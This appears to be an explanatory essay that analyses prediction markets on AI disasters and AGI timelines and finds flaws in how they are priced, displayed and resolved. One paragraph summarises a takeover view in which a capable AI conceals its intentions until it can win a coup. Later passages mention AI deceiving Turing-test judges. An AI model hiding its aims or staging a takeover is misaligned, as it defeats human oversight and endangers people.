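Some Manifold users accept all this and treat extinction markets as polls weighted by mana. Someone who buys YES then spends mana to register an opinion, and perhaps people who do that think harder than people who tick a box. But a poll normally counts each person once, while on Manifold a user with Ṁ50,000 can outvote dozens of others, even if the balance came from luck. The price also mixes the opinions of YES buyers with the financial calculations of NO buyers, so it doesn't match the average view of either group.

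When moderators drop such a market from the site's rankings, bettors lose one of the few reasons to bet carefully in a market that can't pay out. Manifold may keep subsidising the market if it seems valuable.

### Betting on smaller disasters

Because traders can collect their winnings after a disaster that kills a thousand people, a Manifold user called Scrooge McDuck created a series of markets on whether an AI disaster would kill at least a given number of people before 2029. Each market used a higher number than the last, to show how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Deaths from plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a disaster falls by a constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold.

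If the markets gave 10% for a thousand deaths and 5% for ten thousand, the factor for each tenfold increase in deaths would be one half. Getting from a thousand deaths to eight billion takes about seven tenfold increases, so the estimated chance of extinction would be roughly 10% × 0.5^7, or a little under 0.1%, without anyone having to bet on extinction.

The actual market prices were unusable for this estimate. Around the start of 2025, they implied a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000. These cannot both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Both markets had fewer than 15 traders, and the market for 100,000 deaths had 28.

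What counts as an AI disaster is also unclear. One trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. Scrooge McDuck hadn't decided, but said it would depend partly on how much of the pathogen's danger came from the AI's work and how much human error was to blame. Another market, which did count people's misuse of AI, stood at 32% for a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030. Someone asked whether financial damage would include the roughly $1 trillion that technology shares lost when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025.

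Metaculus had a question about whether the world's population would fall by at least 10% this century. Most forecasters would survive such a fall and could see their scores. The median forecast was 33%. On a second question, forecasters gave a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if this happened, and multiplying the two gives about 13%. Metaculus forecasters don't have to tie up money for decades, so the wait matters less than on Manifold. But they disagreed widely on the second question: a quarter gave 15% or less, and a quarter gave 75% or more.

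These questions help estimate the risk of extinction only if large disasters resemble small ones. Some of the people most worried about AI expect a few minor accidents and then a sudden takeover, because a capable AI would have no reason to reveal its intentions before it could win. On that view, a decade without a serious AI disaster would be weak evidence of safety. Young's model is closer to this view than to a continuous range of disaster sizes, since it ends in a coup that either succeeds or fails. But a failed coup could easily kill enough people to settle one of the markets on smaller disasters.

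## The AGI timelines dashboard and the Manifold market it displays

Young's dashboard of AGI timelines, on the Goodheart Labs website, shows five forecasts and combines them into one date. Three come from Metaculus, one from Manifold and one from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on future events. Most of the forecasts extend beyond three years, and Young wrote in 2023 that forecasts that far ahead were terrible.

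### Five questions on one page

All five questions involve a Turing test, in which judges talk to an AI and to humans and try to tell which is which. They differ in how hard the test is and what else the AI has to do.

- **Weakly general AI (Metaculus).** One system must pass a fairly easy text-only Turing test and also do well on a reading test, a school maths exam and an old video game.
- **General AI (Metaculus).** The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio. The system must also be competent in many fields, solve programming problems and, given suitable robotic hardware, assemble a model Ferrari. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies this question, reproduces the rules.
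- **A difficult Turing test (Metaculus).** The judges have PhD-level knowledge of AI, and the humans competing with the AI have PhD-level knowledge of a science or engineering subject.
- **"AGI When?" (Manifold).** Traders bet on the year in which an AI will be able to pass a test of roughly this difficulty.
- **A Turing test before 2030 (Kalshi).** Traders bet on yes or no.

The forecast dates depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In December 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027. In February 2026, they gave general AI a 50% chance by November 2033. Both figures appear in *Timeline*, a web page that collects predictions about AGI. The midpoint between the two dates is late 2030, but a forecaster who agreed with both would have no reason to expect anything in particular to happen then.

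Merging the questions also makes the forecasters look less certain than they are. Suppose everybody were sure that weakly general AI would arrive in 2027 and general AI in 2033. An average of the two forecasts would show a spread of six years, even though nobody doubted either date.

The Kalshi market is especially hard to combine with the others because it gives a probability for only one deadline. A 40% chance before 2030 is compatible with the probability reaching 50% in 2031 or in 2060, so anyone who turns it into a curve has to assume the probabilities for all other dates.

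The five forecasts also aren't independent. The Manifold market refers traders to a Metaculus question for its testing criteria, so the dashboard partly counts the same question twice. And if nobody holds a serious Turing test, or AI companies train their models to admit to being AIs, all five forecasts could give dates that are too late for the same reason, and averaging them wouldn't remove the error.

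### Who has used the dashboard

Alexander mentioned the dashboard on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026, in one line near the end of a round-up of markets, and didn't discuss its forecast. Earlier in the same column, he had complained that activity on prediction markets was mostly gambling, especially on sports. He listed some questions he thought important disagreements depended on, including whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI. He also noted that one site's markets on which company would have the best AI stopped at the middle of the year. The dashboard's forecast extends further than that.

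*Timeline* made more substantial use of the dashboard, citing its combined estimate on 23 May 2026, which was 2031 with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. *Timeline* lists this beside predictions from executives, researchers and surveys, which range from the end of 2026 (Elon Musk) to an even chance by 2047 (a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers). It treats the interval as more informative than any single date, and includes a warning that the dashboard merges differently worded questions.

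The dashboard seems useful for showing a newcomer that forecasters take AGI in the next decade seriously but disagree by many years. It is much less useful for deciding between 2030 and 2032, since weighting the questions differently could move its estimate by two years.

### What the Manifold market asks

Manifold's own ManifoldAI account, not Young, created *AGI When?*, the market on the dashboard. It has about 1,100 traders and a volume of Ṁ1.1 million, far more than any of Young's AI markets. It also supplies the date for a large countdown clock on Manifold's AI page.

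The market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the humans do their best to prove they are human. The description refers to the Metaculus question for details, and to a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether an AI will pass by 2029. In that bet, the AI wins if the judges can't "reliably" identify it. One trader wondered what percentage would count as reliable, because a committee might want more evidence than two judges out of three.

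The criteria were still labelled a draft in 2026. Read literally, they require only that a capable AI exists, not that anyone tests it. Without a test, someone at Manifold would have to judge whether an AI could have passed. Traders discussing this thought nobody had planned a test other than the one promised for the Kurzweil bet in 2029. One suggested that the most likely way to settle the market was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede.

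Some traders also doubted that passing the test is a good sign of AGI. Around autumn 2024, one argued that a well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect, because companies train their models to be more truthful and polite than people are. Another replied that an AGI could, by definition, pass. That holds if the AI is willing to play the part of a human. But a company might never release a model that lies well for two hours, in which case the test could be passed years after AI gains the ability it is supposed to measure.

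An AI has already passed an easier test. In spring 2025, traders discussed a study in which people chatting for five minutes picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. One trader bought shares in an early date because of it. Another, who had tried the experiment online, was unimpressed by the judges, who would have been right more often if they had guessed at random.

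### Why the date moved

Manifold displays an "expected" year at the top of the market. Stored copies show how that figure has changed, though the date a copy was stored isn't always the date of the price it shows.

| Probable date of the price | Expected year | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 2032 | Ṁ650,000 |
| 8 April 2025 | 2031 | Ṁ970,000 |
| 18 May 2025 | 2034 | Ṁ980,000 |
| Between May 2025 and February 2026 | 2046 | Ṁ1.1 million |
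| February or March 2026 | 2036 and 2038 | Ṁ1.1 million |

The 2046 figure is probably older than the figures in the two copies stored on 7 March, although the copy showing it has the latest storage date, 9 May 2026. That copy lacks several comments from about February 2026 that appear in both March copies. The latest figures that can be dated with reasonable confidence are therefore 2036 and 2038, from the March copies, whose comments are identical.

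The table also omits a dip in which the date fell by about five years over the winter of 2024–25 and then rose again. In about February 2025, a trader asked on Manifold why the date had just moved from 2027 to 2029. That month, *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of forecasting sites, found that Manifold traders gave AGI about an even chance of arriving before 2028, while Metaculus forecasters gave it an even chance by mid-2030.

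A trader on a related Manifold market, *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, blamed hype for the price drop. The trader's explanation was that expectations ran high in early 2025 after OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and fell once people used the models that followed. The same trader then noticed that the price had begun to drop before o3's release in April, which doesn't fit this explanation very well.

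Still, forecasts elsewhere also shifted toward later AGI. The Metaculus date for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in late 2025, according to *Timeline*. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, which doesn't mention a Turing test, fell from 52% in April 2025 to 29% in a copy saved a year later. Doubts about the test alone can't explain either change, so traders probably did come to expect AGI later.

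Doubts about the test may explain some of the rest. In early 2026 one trader sold Ṁ163 of shares and called the market "fundamentally flawed" because it required someone to organise a test and someone else to build a deceptive model. But traders had raised much the same objection in 2024, when the date was 2032, so it could have pushed the date later only if more traders had since come to believe it.

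AI continued to improve in 2026. In February, a trader posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. *Timeline* reports that in April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of the risks, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%* mentions scientific breakthroughs that AI contributed to later in the year. The March prices can't show how traders reacted to these later events, so the estimates of 2036 and 2038 are best treated as out of date in late 2026.

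### An expected year is not a halfway point

The word "expected" suggests the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. That would be the median. Manifold actually displays the mean: it multiplies each year by its probability and adds the results. If traders put 60% on 2032 and 40% on 2050, the end of the market's range, the mean is

0.6 × 2032 + 0.4 × 2050 ≈ 2039.

The median is still 2032, and in this example nobody thinks that AGI will arrive in 2039.

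In spring 2025, a trader noticed that the headline was 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. In a copy of Manifold's *AGI When?* from May, another trader explains that the headline is a weighted sum. According to the market's description, its purpose is to find the community's median prediction, so the headline is the wrong statistic for that purpose.

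This makes comparisons with Metaculus misleading, because Metaculus dates are usually medians. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that nearly 2,000 forecasts on the general AI question gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. Manifold's copy of that question had an expected year of 2036 in April. The two questions have the same rules, so some or all of the three-year gap could come from comparing a mean with a median. The copy also had only 23 traders, so it might have been badly priced.

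The end of the range causes a different error, because the last answer means "2049 or later". Somebody who expects AGI in 2150 affects the displayed mean no more than somebody who expects it in 2049, so the true mean could be much later. In about March 2025, Young asked on the market page whether a bet on 2049 also covered later years, and other traders told him that it did. One of them, dreev, had bet heavily on "after 2025" without considering what would happen if AGI arrived in 2051, and thanked him for asking.

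The last answer also strongly influences the headline figure. Moving 11 percentage points of probability from 2032 to the end of the range adds about two years, enough to explain the difference between the two March copies. If traders' other bets averaged 2032, they would need to have put roughly 80% on the last answer for the mean to reach 2046. That is hard to reconcile with other forecasts from the period, and a large bet or a display fault seems more likely than a considered change of mind.

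Large bets have distorted the market before. In a copy of Manifold's *AGI When?*, an early commenter complained that traders couldn't place standing orders and that one person could shift the date if nobody was ready to reverse the change. The probability of 2043 was then three times that of 2042 or 2044, and it jumped to 13% as the commenter was writing. Moving 10 percentage points from 2030 to 2043 would make the mean 1.3 years later.

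### Waiting until 2049 to be paid

As with the extinction markets, the long wait for a payout gives traders little reason to correct prices for distant dates. Suppose a share in "2049 or later" costs Ṁ0.10 and a trader thinks it has a 20% chance of paying Ṁ1. The trader expects to double the money over about 23 years, or about 3% a year, while a good bet on next month's news could earn more than that in a week.

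Small errors in the prices of distant years add up. If each of the fifteen years from 2035 to 2049 is priced one percentage point too high, and 2030 is priced fifteen points too low, the mean comes out almost two years too late, though the median might not change.

The market also has a weaker version of the payout problem that affects extinction markets. One trader argued that the only sensible bet on AGI was NO, because AGI would quickly become superintelligent and "we're all done for anyways". Another replied that people would be fine for quite some time. Anyone who agrees with the first trader has a reason to bet against early dates even if they think those dates are likely, which would also make the displayed year later.

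### The series whose creator left

A market lasting decades also needs somebody to resolve it. A user called RemNi created 25 markets, one for each year from 2024 to 2048, on whether AGI would arrive before that year. RemNi's definition of AGI included the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", and RemNi promised to stay close to the general consensus on what the term means. By about March 2025, RemNi had deleted the account.

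The series was quite popular, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had 316 traders in April 2025. That month, traders in the series put the probability of AGI at 5% before 2026, 65% before 2030 and 90% before 2048. The 65% was close to the 62% that "AGI When?" traders gave for the same period that spring, although a reader comparing the series with the headline of 2031 would have missed the agreement. The prices were slightly inconsistent, with AGI before 2038 at 79% and AGI before 2039 at 78%, even though a later deadline can't be less likely to be met.

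Dreev, who was also a moderator, proposed resolving the series in line with "AGI When?". Many traders objected. Some had bet NO because they thought RemNi would not accept a Turing test, and one predicted that a test of deception would resolve a year or two late. Dreev then suggested a standard from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which requires an AI that can do everything a remote employee can do. One trader thought this was too weak, because an AI might do such a job without learning from experience.

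They also disagreed about whether an AI would have to retrain itself constantly to count as learning, or whether keeping good notes would be enough. In 2026 an account describing itself as three copies of Anthropic's Claude joined the discussion of AGI before 2027. It wrote that the copies were not AGI, partly because they regularly lost their working memory and had to reconstruct it from notes.

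Cancelling the markets would have avoided choosing a definition, but it would also have taken back profits that people had made years earlier. Dreev, the moderator leading the discussion, disclosed large bets on NO in a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and another trader suggested bringing in moderators who had no position.

On 2 November 2025 a moderator called Stralor linked the series to another Manifold market, on the specific year AGI arrives. If that market resolves NO for a given year and every earlier one, so does RemNi's. If it resolves YES, the moderators will look into the details before deciding, which makes NO much easier to reach than YES. One trader thought the price of AGI before 2027 had dropped partly because people realised that moderators would be more conservative than RemNi.

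"AGI When?" is safer in this respect because a company account owns it. But the company would have to still exist in 2049, and its staff would face the same argument about definitions.

### Manifold's record on other questions

Manifold stated in 2025 that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. This is a claim about calibration, which means that about 70% of questions priced at 70% should resolve YES. Manifold also reported that it beat every other prediction market platform on the 2022 US midterm elections and did about as well as the election forecaster FiveThirtyEight. Calibration City, a website that Young has supported, lets people compare the calibration of several forecasting platforms.

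A good record on resolved questions is some reason to trust Manifold on elections and product launches, but a much weaker reason to trust it on AGI. Calibration is measured across many forecasts, and AGI will arrive at most once under any given definition. The record also includes few questions that take decades to resolve, which are the ones where locked-up mana and missing creators cause the most trouble.

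The resolved AGI questions don't help much. RemNi's markets for AGI before 2024 and before 2025 both resolved NO, as someone who expected AGI in 2030 and someone who thought it impossible would both have predicted. An average error of 4 percentage points would also matter a great deal for the question of AGI before 2027, which stood at 3% in a copy saved in May 2026.

Forecasters' predictions about AI over a year or two are only a partial test of their AGI timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. But two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031,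 and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away.
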